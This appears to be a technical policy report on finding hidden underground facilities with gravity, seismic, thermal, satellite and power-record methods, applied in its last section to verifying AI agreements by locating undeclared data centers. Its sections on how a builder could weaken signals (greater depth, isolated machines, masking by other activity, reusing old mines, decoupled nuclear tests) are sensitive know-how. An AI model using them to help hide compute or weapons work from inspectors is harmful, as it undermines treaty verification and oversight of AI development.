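Even if all that rock were gone, gravity at the surface would fall by only about 17 µGal, compared with 66 µGal for the hall. In fact the explosion pushes most of the rock aside, and the compressed rock around the cavity largely makes up for the missing mass. Gravity surveys are therefore better at finding a hall than a fresh test cavity. Magnetic and electrical surveys may help test ban inspectors more, because a test needs cables and often a steel-lined shaft, and some of that metal is near the surface.

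Drilling into the cavity would provide conclusive proof of a nuclear test by bringing up radioactive rock. Summers and Bramnik rated drilling as only a concept for the 2026 exercise, which makes it the least developed step.

### The Jordan exercise

In November 2014 the CTBTO sent a full team of 40 inspectors to a 1,000 km² area beside the Dead Sea for a five-week exercise. Mackby, who was there as a technical observer, describes it in detail. About 200 experts took part, including the people who ran the exercise and played the inspected state, with 150 tonnes of equipment. The organisers shortened the first phase from 25 days to ten.

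In the scenario, a magnitude 4 tremor and a trace of xenon-133 led Alluvia to accuse its neighbour, Maridia, of a nuclear test. Maridia blamed an earthquake and a medical isotope factory. Helicopters covered the whole area while teams on the ground looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere. After ten days and 137 field missions, the inspectors had marked 29 places of interest and soon concentrated on two.

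At the first site, a short dirt road and some newly laid stones led to a locked, grated door in a hillside, and the inspectors suspected a tunnel. They drew air from behind the door for analysis and later began a gravity survey on the hill above, though Mackby gives no result for it. The second site was an old quarry with a pipe and wires sticking out of the ground, cracked buildings nearby and a recently improved road. Maridia declared a restricted site there and delayed the soil probes for several days.

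Soil gas that the probes collected from the quarry contained both kinds of xenon and argon-37, which one expert called strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia still denied everything. The treaty leaves it to member states, not inspectors, to rule on the matter.

John Walker, the head of the evaluation team, judged the exercise successful "on its own terms", according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, but those terms were fairly narrow. The organisers had injected the radioactive gases into samples before the laboratory analysed them, so the exercise could not show whether gas from a real test would have reached the probes. According to *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016), the geophysical surveys targeted shallow objects such as pipes and borehole casings, so nobody had to find a deep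 cavity. A later guide for inspectors, *Guide for Tunnels and Voids Detection Using High Resolution Microgravity* (Issawy, 2017), includes calculated examples of gravity signals from tunnels, but these cannot replace a field test on a deep cavity.

Experts also told Mackby that some inspectors missed obvious clues, and that the team took too few samples and was slow to find radioactive iodine at the quarry. A camera and several radiation detectors failed, and rodents chewed through cables almost every day. A real team would probably have these ordinary problems too, with a less cooperative host.

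### Kazakhstan and Namibia

The first large exercise took place in 2008 at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Meier (2008) describes the scenario, in which a state called Arcania claimed that a magnitude 4.05 event at its former weapons test site was an earthquake. Inspectors tried ten techniques in this exercise, compared with 15 in Jordan. They did no gravity mapping or active seismic surveys, and they only demonstrated argon sampling.

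The third exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia, with about 250 experts, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that the teams had about 900 km² to search for planted sites. If the evaluation takes as long as it did after the Jordan exercise, its findings will come out in late 2027.

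The exercise in Namibia may be more relevant than the one in Jordan to searching for an ordinary underground facility. The exercise area includes the Rössing uranium mine and the older Khan Mine, so inspectors had to work among real excavations. Namib Times reports that the soil is naturally rich in uranium, which makes gamma-ray surveys harder to interpret. Argon sampling may have gone less smoothly than in Jordan. In 2025 Summers and Bramnik expected to send the samples to an off-site laboratory because the field equipment was still in development.

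### Searching for a hall instead

Test ban inspectors rely mainly on the tremor from an explosion to narrow their search. They can compare satellite images from before and after its date, and its location reduces the search area from a whole country to 1,000 km² before they travel. Excavating a hall produces no comparable signal. The reference hall would take dozens of blasts, but each would need only about a tonne of explosive, 1/500 of the yield that the CTBTO's network can reliably detect.

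Even a nuclear test may not produce a useful tremor. If the device explodes in a large underground hall, the surrounding air cushions the blast and much less energy enters the rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the United States imitating such a test with ordinary explosives to get better at detecting a kind of testing that China is alleged to be doing in secret. A country worried about muffled tests would have to look for the hall itself, possibly before anyone used it.

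Without a tremor, aftershocks or gas to narrow the search, the geophysical surveys would have to cover far too much ground. A gravity survey able to find the reference hall takes one operator about a week per 500 m × 500 m square, and 1,000 km² contains 4,000 of those squares. If all 40 inspectors did nothing else for the full 130 days, they would cover less than a fifth of the area.

The visual search transfers much better to finding underground facilities. The inspectors in Jordan used it to find both of their main suspect sites, and roads, spoil and doors are signs of any underground work. The locked door in the hillside turned out to be a distraction from the quarry, but it would have been a valuable lead in a search for a bunker. The searchers would lack a second test as specific as xenon detection. Warm exhaust air or a power cable shows that something is running behind the door, but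 many lawful activities need ventilation and power.

Test ban inspectors have to hurry because their evidence decays. An underground hall stays in place, so searchers have more time and could wait for a clear winter night to take thermal images, or leave a muon detector in a borehole for months.

The test ban treaty would be little help in finding other kinds of underground facilities, because its inspectors may look only for facts about a nuclear explosion and the inspected state may hide anything unrelated to one. Inspectors who found a steel door with fans running behind it could ask to test the air for xenon, but they would have no right to know what the fans were cooling.

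## Can these methods search a country, or only check a suspected site?

Satellites can search a whole country without its government's permission. Aircraft can do so in several years if the government allows the flights, but crews on foot can only check sites that someone already suspects. False alarms are often a bigger obstacle than coverage, because a method that works well on one hill can produce thousands of them when applied to a million hills.

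### Area, spacing and permission

Ireland is one of the few countries with a detailed geophysical survey of its whole territory. Geological Survey Ireland's *Ireland completes airborne geophysics survey* reports that the work took 16 years and more than 440,000 km of flying at a height of 60 m. The aircraft measured magnetism, electrical conductivity and natural radioactivity, and could not work in rain, wind or cloud. The flight lines were 200 m apart, according to Geological Survey Ireland's *Tellus Airborne Geophysical Survey Data Release* (2022). Crews had worked faster in the north, flying 82,000 km of lines in 2005 and 2006, according to Geological Survey of Northern Ireland's *The Tellus airborne surveys of Northern Ireland*. Both surveys were done to map geology, not to find tunnels.

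Gravity gradiometers can also cover ground quickly. *Falcon survey Specifications* (2014) describes an Australian survey that flew 4,272 km of lines in six days, 80 m above the ground. That survey would probably have missed the reference hall, which would produce a signal of only about 2.5 eotvos (E) at that height. *Results from FALCON Airborne Gravity Gradiometer Surveys* (Christensen, 2013) compared the same type of instrument with ground measurements at a test site and found an error of 5.6 E. The Australian survey's lines were also 400 m apart, and a hall running midway between two of them would hardly register on either.

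Work on foot is far slower. Keele University's *Typical surveys* describes a search for old workings in an Australian gold mine, in which a crew with two gravimeters took 1,800 readings in three weeks. *A gravimetric assessment of the Gotthard Base Tunnel geological model* reports on a survey in the Alps that took about 17 days to collect 80 readings, even with two helicopter lifts. Some days involved climbing 1,000 m with 20 kg of equipment.

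Whether a method can search a country often depends more on permission than on speed. Satellites need no cooperation from the country below, but a government can refuse to let aircraft in, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to verify international AI agreements.

| Method | Area covered | Spacing | Permission needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
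| Thermal satellites (Landsat 8 and 9) | Any country every 8 days, if the sky is clear | 100 m pixels | None | US Geological Survey; NASA |
| Radar satellites (InSAR) | The United Kingdom, about 244,000 km², in one map from 2015 to 2019 | Search squares 2.24 km wide | None | Anantrasirichai and colleagues |
| Airborne magnetics | 40 km² per flying hour, but about 15 km² a day over the 16 years | 200 m between lines | Airspace | Geological Survey Ireland |
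| Airborne gravity gradiometry | About 260 km² a day | 400 m between lines | Airspace | *Falcon survey Specifications* |
| Existing seismic stations | The contiguous United States, about 8 million km² | About 70 km, if all 1,732 stations ran at once | Access to the data | Marcillo and Maccarthy |
| Geophones for locating machines | 0.16 to 1.4 km² per sensor in rock | At most 400 to 1,200 m in rock, or 40 to 120 m in soil | Access to the land, or secret placement | Happer and colleagues |
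| Gravity on foot, in a mine | About 0.002 km² a day | 5 m | Access to the land | Keele University |
| Gravity on foot, in the Alps | About 5 readings a day | About 700 m along the tunnel | Access to the land | *A gravimetric assessment of the Gotthard Base Tunnel geological model* |

### Searching a million square kilometres

Suppose the reference hall is somewhere in a country of one million km², about the size of Egypt. An aircraft carrying a gradiometer 100 m above the ground would need to fly lines about 100 m apart to ensure that at least one line receives 84% or more of the hall's peak signal. With lines 200 m apart, the strongest signal received could be only half the peak.

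Flight lines 100 m apart add up to 10 km for each square kilometre, or ten million km for the country. Geological Survey Ireland (2017) gives its aircraft's average speed as 200 km/h, so the flying would take 50,000 hours, not counting turns, bad weather or trips to and from the airfield. One aircraft would need 38 years at the pace of the Australian survey, or more than 360 at the average Irish pace. Twenty aircraft could finish in about two years at the Australian pace. A rich and determined government could do that, but it would need a better gradiometer than the one Christensen tested.

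A search for power cables could use wider spacing, because a cable several kilometres long crosses several flight lines even if they are 1 km apart. That would cut the flying to 5,000 hours. The aircraft might still miss a cable running parallel to the lines, and most of the cables it found would belong to the ordinary grid.

Searching the country on foot is not feasible. A gravity survey with a reading every 25 m would need 1.6 billion readings, which would take the Keele crew about 51,000 years.

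Checking one suspected square kilometre takes much less work than searching a country. The same flight lines would take three minutes, and a gravity crew would need 1,681 readings, or about three weeks at the Keele pace. About a dozen geophones would be enough to listen for machines in rock, though deep soil might require several hundred.

Even with new sensors, checking a suspected site is easier than searching a country. Stray and colleagues thought that their quantum gradiometer, mounted on a rail or vehicle, could detect the Birmingham tunnel with ten readings in 15 minutes. That is fast enough to check a street, but at that rate and the half-metre spacing used in their survey, one square kilometre would need four million readings and take more than 11 years.

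### Ten thousand false alarms

False alarms, as well as coverage, limit a country-wide search. If the same country is divided into a million cells of 1 km² and exactly one contains a hidden hall, a survey method that detects the hall 99% of the time and gives a false alarm over 1% of the empty cells would flag about 10,000 empty cells. Nobody has shown that any method performs this well on deep halls.

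The search will almost certainly find the hall, but it will also produce about 10,000 false alarms. A gravity crew that spent three weeks on each one would need 575 years to check them all.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is that an alarm changes the odds of a hall being in a cell as follows:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio in brackets is 99, which is strong evidence, but the odds started at one to a million, so an alarm raises them only to about one to 10,000.

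Now suppose an informer's report narrows the search to 100 cells. The same instrument will give about one false alarm, so each alarm has an even chance of marking the hall. In Korea, defectors' reports often narrowed the drillers' search in this way.

If there is a one-in-five chance that the report is wrong and the hall is outside the 100 cells, an alarm is correct only 44% of the time. The searchers might also spend months investigating the one false alarm and never search the right district.

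A second method helps about as much as good intelligence if its errors are independent of the first method's. Suppose it has the same 99% and 1% rates, and searchers follow up a cell only when both methods give an alarm. False alarms across the whole country then fall from 10,000 to 100. Within the informer's 100 cells, a double alarm is correct about 99% of the time.

Requiring both alarms also means missing more halls. If each method detects 99% of halls, the pair still detects 98%. If each detects 70%, which may be more realistic, the pair detects only 49%.

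### When two methods make the same mistake

The fall from 10,000 false alarms to 100 depends on the methods giving false alarms for unrelated reasons. A natural cave reduces gravity, resists electric current and reflects seismic waves, just as an underground hall does. If caves cause half of the gravity survey's false alarms and the seismic survey also flags every one of those caves, about 5,050 false alarms remain instead of 100. Adding a resistivity survey would hardly help, but listening for pumps would help much more because natural caves don't contain pumps.

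Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they describe as independent. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power, so the records can reveal something that the images miss. The two sources are less independent in their false alarms, because a large industrial plant may have both prominent cooling equipment and a steady load day and night, and would then stand out in both.

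Different methods can also miss the same hall for the same reason. Thermal cameras, geophones and magnetic sensors all rely on signals from running machines, so if the operator shuts the plant down for a week, three negative results from that week are barely stronger evidence of absence than one.

The problem arises even within a single survey. *Gravity Methods*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, notes that errors from variations in soil thickness are similar at neighbouring stations. A patch of thick soil may therefore lower ten readings in a row, which look convincing together even though they all share the same error.

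### Using one sensor to aim another

Searchers can avoid much of this work by cueing, which means using one method to choose where to apply the next. To look for a hidden hall without needing the country's permission, they might begin with archived satellite pictures of the whole country and pick out fresh spoil, new roads and unexplained entrances. Radar images could then show whether the ground nearby sank at about the same time, and high-resolution thermal images could show whether a vent stays warm before dawn.

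If aircraft can fly over the area, they can be used to look for a power cable leading to the suspected hill. Happer and colleagues considered it a key goal of such mapping to find the substations that feed a facility. Finding a substation can help identify a particular power line to measure more closely. Geophones, gravimeters and drills are used last because they need the most access and cover the least ground. Nuclear test ban inspectors would follow a similar order, starting from a detected tremor.

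The satellite search should have a low threshold for flagging a site, because a bunker that the analyst rejects may never get a second look, while a quarry flagged by mistake wastes a few hours of later work. The threshold for sending in a drilling rig should be much higher.

If two independent satellite methods reduced the million cells to about 100, ten gravity crews could check them all in about seven months (300 crew-weeks). That would be a large but feasible project. The satellite stage is the weak point, because a builder who reuses an old mine may leave no fresh spoil for analysts to find.

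### Searching with geophysics

Koopmanschap and Barten describe geophysical intelligence as "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because its sensors have to be near the suspected facility. They cite *MASINT* (2022), an introduction to intelligence from physical signatures by ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies. But *MASINT* does not say this, and it lists the construction of underground facilities among the things geophysical sensors might detect.

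Most of these instruments cannot search a country. Gravimeters, muon detectors and close-in geophones work far too slowly or over too short a range. Electromagnetic induction may be too slow even for a single site, because its sensors are closely spaced.

InSAR is a partial exception. Anantrasirichai and colleagues used it to search the whole United Kingdom for sinking ground, and it would also work in a country that refused to cooperate. At their 2% false-alarm rate, a search of a million km² would produce about 4,000 false alarms, which is manageable if analysts can explain most of them from satellite pictures. But a deep hall in dry, hard rock may cause no measurable sinking, so the search would work only for some facilities. ODNI also classifies radar separately from geophysics, so whether InSAR counts as an exception depends partly on how geophysics is defined.

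Existing seismic networks can also help search a country. They record continuously, so an analyst can search years of data without fieldwork. A dense national network can often detect quarry blasts, so it might also record the blasting for a large underground hall. Repeated blasts at a place with no known quarry would be a strong reason to examine the site.

The same networks would be nearly useless for finding the hall's pumps afterwards, because stations 70 km apart are at about 60 times the widest spacing that Happer and colleagues recommend for rock. Also, the government being investigated may run the stations, and those across the border would detect only the larger blasts.

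Airborne magnetic surveys are harder to classify. Ireland's survey shows that a country can map its entire territory this way, so the main obstacles to a search are permission, money and the number of cables unrelated to underground facilities.

### What a negative result proves

A survey that finds nothing lowers the chance that a hall is there, by an amount that depends on the survey's detection rate. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance of a hall under a hill. A negative result from a method with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate cuts that chance to 1%. If the method detects only half of such halls, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance falls to 34%.

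No method has one detection rate for every void, because a large, shallow hall is much easier to detect than a small, deep tunnel. A useful negative result therefore states a limit on size and depth. Happer and colleagues calculated that a gradiometer with a 1 E threshold can detect a long tunnel in rock of density 2 g/cm³ if

Z + h ≤ 29R

Here Z is the depth of the tunnel's centre, h is the sensor's height above the ground and R is the tunnel's radius. In the reference site's denser rock, the 29 becomes 33. The equivalent limit for a gravimeter on the ground in that rock is Z ≤ 109R²/T, where Z and R are in metres and T is the threshold in microgals (µGal).

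The table gives the greatest depth at which each survey could rule out a long, empty tunnel. The 50 µGal column applies if variation in the rock hides any smaller signal.

| Tunnel diameter | Gravimeter, 10 µGal threshold | Gravimeter, 50 µGal threshold | Gradiometer 100 m up, 1 E threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 11 m | 2 m | Cannot rule it out at any depth |
| 5 m | 68 m | 14 m | Cannot rule it out at any depth |
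| 10 m | 270 m | 55 m | 65 m |

An inspector who surveys a hill of uneven rock with a gravimeter and finds no tunnel should report that there is probably no long, empty tunnel 10 m or more across with its centre less than 55 m down, rather than that the hill contains no tunnels. "Probably" is necessary because the survey would miss a signal exactly at the detection threshold about half the time. The inspector should also explain that "long" means several times the tunnel's depth, and that water or heavy equipment inside the tunnel would weaken the signal.

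For methods that detect operating machinery, the limit should specify the power and dates. For example, thermal images might rule out an upward-facing vent releasing several megawatts of heat on five particular nights.

Gaps in coverage weaken the result further. If inspectors cannot enter 5% of the area, and the hall is equally likely to be anywhere in it, their chance of finding it cannot exceed 95%, however good the instruments are. Partial gaps are easier to overlook because they appear as covered on the survey map. The Irish aircraft normally flew at 60 m but climbed to 305 m over large towns. A gradiometer on board would have measured a signal of about 3.3 E from the reference hall at 60 m, but only 0.3 E at 305 m. A negative result would therefore be much weaker evidence over the towns, and many strategic bunkers are in or near cities.

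## What can a builder do to weaken the signals, and what remains?

The reference site's builder has done nothing to hide it except put it under 100 m of rock. Digging deeper, isolating the machines, working beside a noisy factory and moving into an old mine would each weaken some of its signals. None of these would reduce the electricity the site uses or the heat it has to release.

### Greater depth

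A builder could put the hall's roof at a depth of 200 m instead of 100 m. The National Research Council estimated that most command posts and missile tunnels were less than 250 m deep, so this would not be unusual. The table shows the effect on a sensor directly above the hall.

| Signal | Roof at 100 m | Roof at 200 m | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity anomaly | 66 µGal | 22 µGal | 33% |
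| Gravity gradient | 9 E | 2 E | 20% |
| Settlement, at 0.5% volume loss | 10 mm | 4 mm | 37% |
| 60 Hz vibration, if 10 mW enters hard rock | 0.07 µm/s | 0.03 µm/s | 44% |
| Magnetic field of a machine (1 A m²) | 0.1 pT | 0.01 pT | 13% |
| Heat to release | 10 MW | 10 MW | 100% |

The anomaly, gradient and settlement all fall by more than they would for an endless tunnel, because the hall is now short compared with its depth. The missing mass is the same, but its effect is spread over a wider area, so it is easier to confuse with geology. A drop of a third of a percent in the density of the top 60 m of rock would now produce a similar signal.

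The settlement figure assumes that volume loss stays the same. In strong rock, volume loss would probably double because the weight pressing on the hall doubles. The surface would then sink only about a quarter less than it would above the shallower hall, and the settlement would be less than a millimetre at either depth. A deeper hall is also more likely to drain groundwater, which can cause far more sinking than the excavation itself, as it did above the Gotthard tunnel.

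Building deeper does not reduce the heat signal. The flow of cooling water depends only on the heat output and on how much the water warms, so a deeper facility must still send 240 litres a second to the same coolers, through a longer pipe. Conduction through the rock cannot replace the cooling water, because it was already negligible at the original depth and deeper rock is usually slightly warmer.

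Building deeper mainly means more tunnelling. A ramp that drops 1 m in every 10 needs another kilometre to go 100 m deeper. If the ramp is 5 m across, that adds about 20,000 m³ of spoil, a third as much as the hall itself. Under a mountainside that rises at 30 degrees, a level tunnel gains 100 m of cover in about 170 m, so the same depth takes much less tunnelling.

Deep facilities still have entrances. The National Research Council described a command post under 400 to 700 m of rock that had a vertical shaft and two tunnel entrances, 7 m and 9 m wide. The council noted that such facilities typically have redundant ventilation, power and communications, which protect against attack but give a searcher more outlets to find.

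### Quieter machines

Engineers often mount pumps and fans in ordinary buildings on springs or rubber. A machine on soft mounts bounces at a natural frequency f₀. When it vibrates at a frequency f well above f₀, roughly (f₀/f)² of the vibrating force reaches the floor. If f₀ is 5 Hz, about 4% of the force gets through at 25 Hz and 0.25% at 100 Hz.

To recover a 25-fold loss by averaging, a searcher using geophones would have to record 625 times as long, and few motors hold their speed steady enough for that. Low frequencies survive best because the mounts reduce vibration little near f₀ and rock absorbs less at low frequencies, so the slowest machines are the best targets for a searcher who suspects good mounts.

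Vibration can still bypass the mounts, for example through rigid water pipes, which seem to have carried a chiller's vibration between buildings at Virgo. Happer and colleagues listed exposed water and sewer pipes among the surfaces where a laser might pick up a facility's vibration. One badly mounted pump can also stay as loud as before even if the others are quiet, and isolating machines in the hall does not quiet cooling fans on the surface.

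Magnetic shielding is less effective at shortening the detection range. A machine's magnetic field falls off as 1/r³, so reducing it 100-fold shortens the range by a factor of only about 4.6. The supply cable outside the hall may be easier to detect than the machine anyway.

Isolation costs the builder little compared with digging, but it affects only vibration and magnetic fields. It does not change the hall, the spoil, the power demand or the heat.

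### Masking by other activity

A builder can also rely on other activity to mask a signal or give it another plausible source. If a nearby quarry makes the ground noise ten times stronger, a geophone has to record 100 times as long to detect the same steady tone.

Heat and electricity use are harder to mask, but a large factory can be a plausible source of both. The reference site's 10 MW would double the consumption of a factory that uses 10 MW, but add only 10% to that of a factory that uses 100 MW. To notice the 10% increase, an analyst would have to know the larger factory's normal consumption to better than 10%. The builder therefore needs a large, genuine business as cover, with its own employees, suppliers and inspectors.

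The best-known case of masking comes from the Korean border, where Happer and colleagues report that North Korea used nearby artillery practice to cover the tremors from tunnel blasting. They concluded that a determined builder can disguise construction in many places. They give no dates or recordings, so it is hard to judge how many blasts the artillery hid.

Small tunnels probably made this easier. Each blast may have needed no more than a few tens of kilograms of explosive, compared with about a tonne per blast at the reference hall. A shell that bursts on the surface puts most of its energy into the air. Its tremor reaches a listener two kilometres away in less than half a second, and its bang arrives after about six seconds. A listener with microphones as well as geophones could look for tremors with no matching bang, though this would be difficult during heavy firing.

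Artillery did not hide everything in Korea. Underground explosions and steam still gave away the first tunnel, and gunfire does nothing about steam.

In January 2024, North Korea claimed that it had tricked South Korea into mistaking explosive charges for artillery fire. NK News' *Why North Korea claims it hoodwinked Seoul with deceptive shelling operation* (2024) reports that experts doubted this and suspected misinformation, so the claim is poor evidence that masking works.

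### Muffled nuclear tests

The longest-running debate about underground concealment concerns nuclear tests. A bomb that explodes in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends a strong shock into the ground. In a large cavity, the pressure on the walls can be low enough for the rock to flex and spring back instead of breaking, so the seismic waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling.

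*Sensitivity of seismically cued antineutrino detectors to nuclear explosions* (2017) cites estimates that a well-engineered cavity can make an explosion of up to a kiloton look as much as 70 times smaller, and some larger explosions 10 to 20 times smaller. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, based on chemical explosions. A one-kiloton test might therefore look as small as 14 tons in a well-engineered cavity, or 100 to 200 tons in a tunnel, all below the 500 tons that the test ban treaty's monitoring network can reliably identify.

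The United States and the Soviet Union both tried decoupling. The American test, Sterling, took place in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier and larger nuclear explosion. It confirmed that a cavity weakens the seismic signal, but did not show that anyone could dig one in secret. Digging a spherical cavity 40 m across would mean removing 33,500 m³ of rock, more than half as much as for the reference hall. The builder would replace a strong signal that lasts seconds with the signals from months of excavation.

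The dispute became public again in February 2026, when an American official accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A second official described a magnitude 2.75 explosion at the Lop Nur test site that did not resemble mining or an earthquake, National Herald reported in *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. CTBTO (2026) said its network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size it can identify as a nuclear test. Their estimated positions are almost 60 km apart.

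Other public evidence has not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, but noted that the site is large and that a test might have left nothing visible. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* describes a computer search for weaker events that day. The candidates it found were in places where natural or industrial tremors are common, and analysts had not yet reviewed them. If China did muffle a test, doing so prevented public proof, though others still suspected that a test had taken place.

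Searchers have responded by looking for signals that a cavity does not muffle. In September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives along with tracer substances in a Nevada tunnel. NNSA (2026) lists seismometers, low-frequency sound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and gas samplers among the instruments, but gives no results. Gas is the most practical of these signals. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* suggests that gas seeping through cracks would easily expose a muffled test. That seems too confident, because well-sealed rock can trap gas, and any gas that escapes has to be sampled in the right place. A nuclear explosion also emits antineutrinos, particles that rock hardly stops. These would reveal the true yield, but a detector would have to be enormous.

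### An existing mine

A builder who reuses an old mine avoids most of the evidence of digging, because the digging happened long ago. The mine's adits, roads and spoil heaps may already appear in the oldest satellite pictures, so comparing images shows no change. The ground above may also have mostly stopped sinking, and there is little or no blasting to record unless the builder enlarges the workings.

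The void is also unremarkable in a mine, where missing rock is expected, even though a gravimeter would still detect it. In a mine with a million cubic metres of workings, the reference hall would make up 6% of the space, and the uncertainty of a gravity survey could easily be larger than that. Better instruments can compensate for extra depth, but they cannot show that an old chamber has a new use.

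Teague and colleagues thought a secret data centre was more likely to be in a mine than on the seabed, partly because the builder could pass construction off as mining and staff could reach the machines to repair them. But the builder has to accept the mine's location, the shape of its chambers, and any flooding or loose rock. Mines also appear on maps, which narrows the search. If a country of a million square kilometres had 5,000 recorded mines, a searcher who suspected the data centre was in one of them would have 200 times fewer places to check than if they had to search every square kilometre.

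New machinery in a mine adds to its electricity use. A disused mine needs little power, so a 10 MW supply would be conspicuous. A working mine hides it better, but its power use should roughly match its output. If a mine uses 50 kilowatt-hours for each tonne of ore, 10 MW running all year corresponds to 1.75 million tonnes, or about 240 loads a day in 20-tonne trucks. An analyst who detected the power use but not the truck traffic would have good reason to investigate.

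Heat is harder to interpret at a mine than elsewhere. Air from deep workings stays close to the temperature of the rock, so an ordinary mine vent can look warm in winter, melting the snow around it, and should look cool in summer. A vent that stays well above the rock's temperature in both seasons is probably carrying heat from machinery.

If inspectors can enter a mine, they could scan its passages, compare them with the recorded plan, and check whether the total space matches the volume of rock that the mine has reported removing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar checks for hidden rooms in data centres. Old mine plans are often incomplete, so a discrepancy would justify a closer look but prove little. The absence of a waste heap is also weak evidence,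 because miners often put waste rock back into old workings.

Unlike most bunkers, a mine also has passages underneath the suspected hall. Inspectors who put a muon detector in one of them could find an undeclared chamber above it within days.

### Does hiding attract attention?

Teague and colleagues argue that the more aggressively a state hides a facility, the more suspicion it attracts. Their examples are maritime: restricting fishing boats, closing areas of sea, planting acoustic decoys, or rejecting a treaty clause that would allow underwater sensors. The argument is fairly strong for these measures because outsiders can see them. It is weak for soft mounts or an extra 100 m of depth, which outsiders cannot see, and weaker still for an old mine, whose main advantage is that it looks ordinary.

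Even a visible measure may be common at innocent sites. Suppose 90% of hidden facilities have closed roads around them, but so do 30% of ordinary mines and military bases. A closed road then triples the odds that a site hides a facility, which raises a 1% probability to about 3%. That may justify taking another satellite picture, but not drilling.

Analysts notice concealment more easily when they know what a site looked like before. At Yongbyon in North Korea, the renovated reactor building drew attention because it had become unusually cold.

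### The signals that are hardest to suppress together

In a facility full of machines, the energy going in and the heat coming out are the hardest combination to hide. Both grow with the power the machines use, and neither depends on depth. Reducing one sign often creates another. A builder who avoids a power line by generating electricity on site has to bring in fuel and get rid of exhaust, and one who replaces warm air with water has to cool or discharge the water. The operator must hide all of these signs for as long as the machines run, because a thermal satellite may detect the heat on a single clear night if it images the right place.

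If the facility is new, excavation adds a third constraint because the builder must dispose of the spoil. Using an old mine avoids this, but inspectors can then check the mine's plans and production records.

A store of missiles or documents, by contrast, may draw only a few kilowatts and receive a truck once a month, so there is little energy or heat to detect. If it is also in an old mine, a searcher outside may be able to measure only a void that was already known.

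## How would a hidden AI data center fare against these methods?

A hidden AI data center would stand out mainly for its heavy electricity use and the heat it released. Otherwise, most instruments could not distinguish it from any other underground hall full of pumps. A determined search would have a good chance of finding a 100 MW site, but a 10 MW site in a working mine or beside a factory could well go undetected.

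### Why an agreement would have to find it

Several proposed treaties would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and inspectors would monitor the chips used for training. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, making sure new chips are monitored, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. If inspectors can't find undeclared chips, they will monitor only the computing that a country chooses to show them.

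Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, as much as the reference site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a higher estimate of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, and Teague and colleagues give 150 to 200 MW for the same number. At those rates, the reference site might hold only 5,000 to 8,000 H100s.

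Even the smaller site could do a lot of training. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to pass 10²⁴ operations, the strictest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. In under four months, the chips could match the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, which would give the same 10 MW hall roughly four times the computing capacity after three years. Heat, vibration and magnetic fields depend on the hall's power draw, so the amount of computing that fits below any detection limit keeps growing.

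### What the proposals say about geophysics

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, five include monitoring of power consumption, and only one, by Scher and Thiergart, includes geophysical sensing. Scher and Thiergart list it as a way to make secret underground data centers less likely, but warn that it may not distinguish them from other underground construction.

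Koopmanschap and Barten treat geophysics only as a way to confirm suspicions. They estimate the size below which a facility would escape detection by satellites, aircraft and power records, but give no such figure for geophysics because, they say, a builder can suppress the signals. They suggest that damping the vibration might be enough, but damping would not affect gravity or muon surveys, which they do not discuss.

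Scher and Thiergart consider detection during digging, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten describe vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from machines already running. Listening for digging is more likely to work because digging is far louder than normal operation, but it would reveal little about a builder who moved into an old mine.

### The reference site as a data center

Koopmanschap and Barten put the floor area of a 10 MW data center at roughly 2,000 m², half that of the reference hall. Halving the hall's length would weaken its gravity signal from 66 to about 41 µGal without changing the heat. At the same density, the 100 MW variant would fill five full-length halls. The table assumes they lie side by side with 30 m of rock between them.

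| Likely signal | At 10 MW | At 100 MW | Who could measure it | Would it tell a data center from a mine, pumping station or bunker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoil | 7,800 truckloads | 39,000 truckloads | Anyone who buys satellite pictures | No |
| Sinking ground, in dry hard rock | Under 1 mm | 1 to 2 mm | Probably nobody, unless the digging drains groundwater | No |
| Heat in cooling water | 240 litres a second, 10 K warmer | 2,400 litres a second, 10 K warmer | Operators of sharp thermal satellites, at the coolers or outlet | Partly; an idle bunker gives off little heat |
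| Current in the supply cable | 175 A at 33 kV | 440 A at 132 kV | Aircraft or ground crews near the cable | Partly, if it stays steady for weeks |
| Vibration of pumps and fans | Uncertain in hard rock | Stronger, but still uncertain | Crews with geophones within a few hundred metres | No |
| Weaker gravity | 66 µGal | About 230 µGal | A crew on the hill | No |
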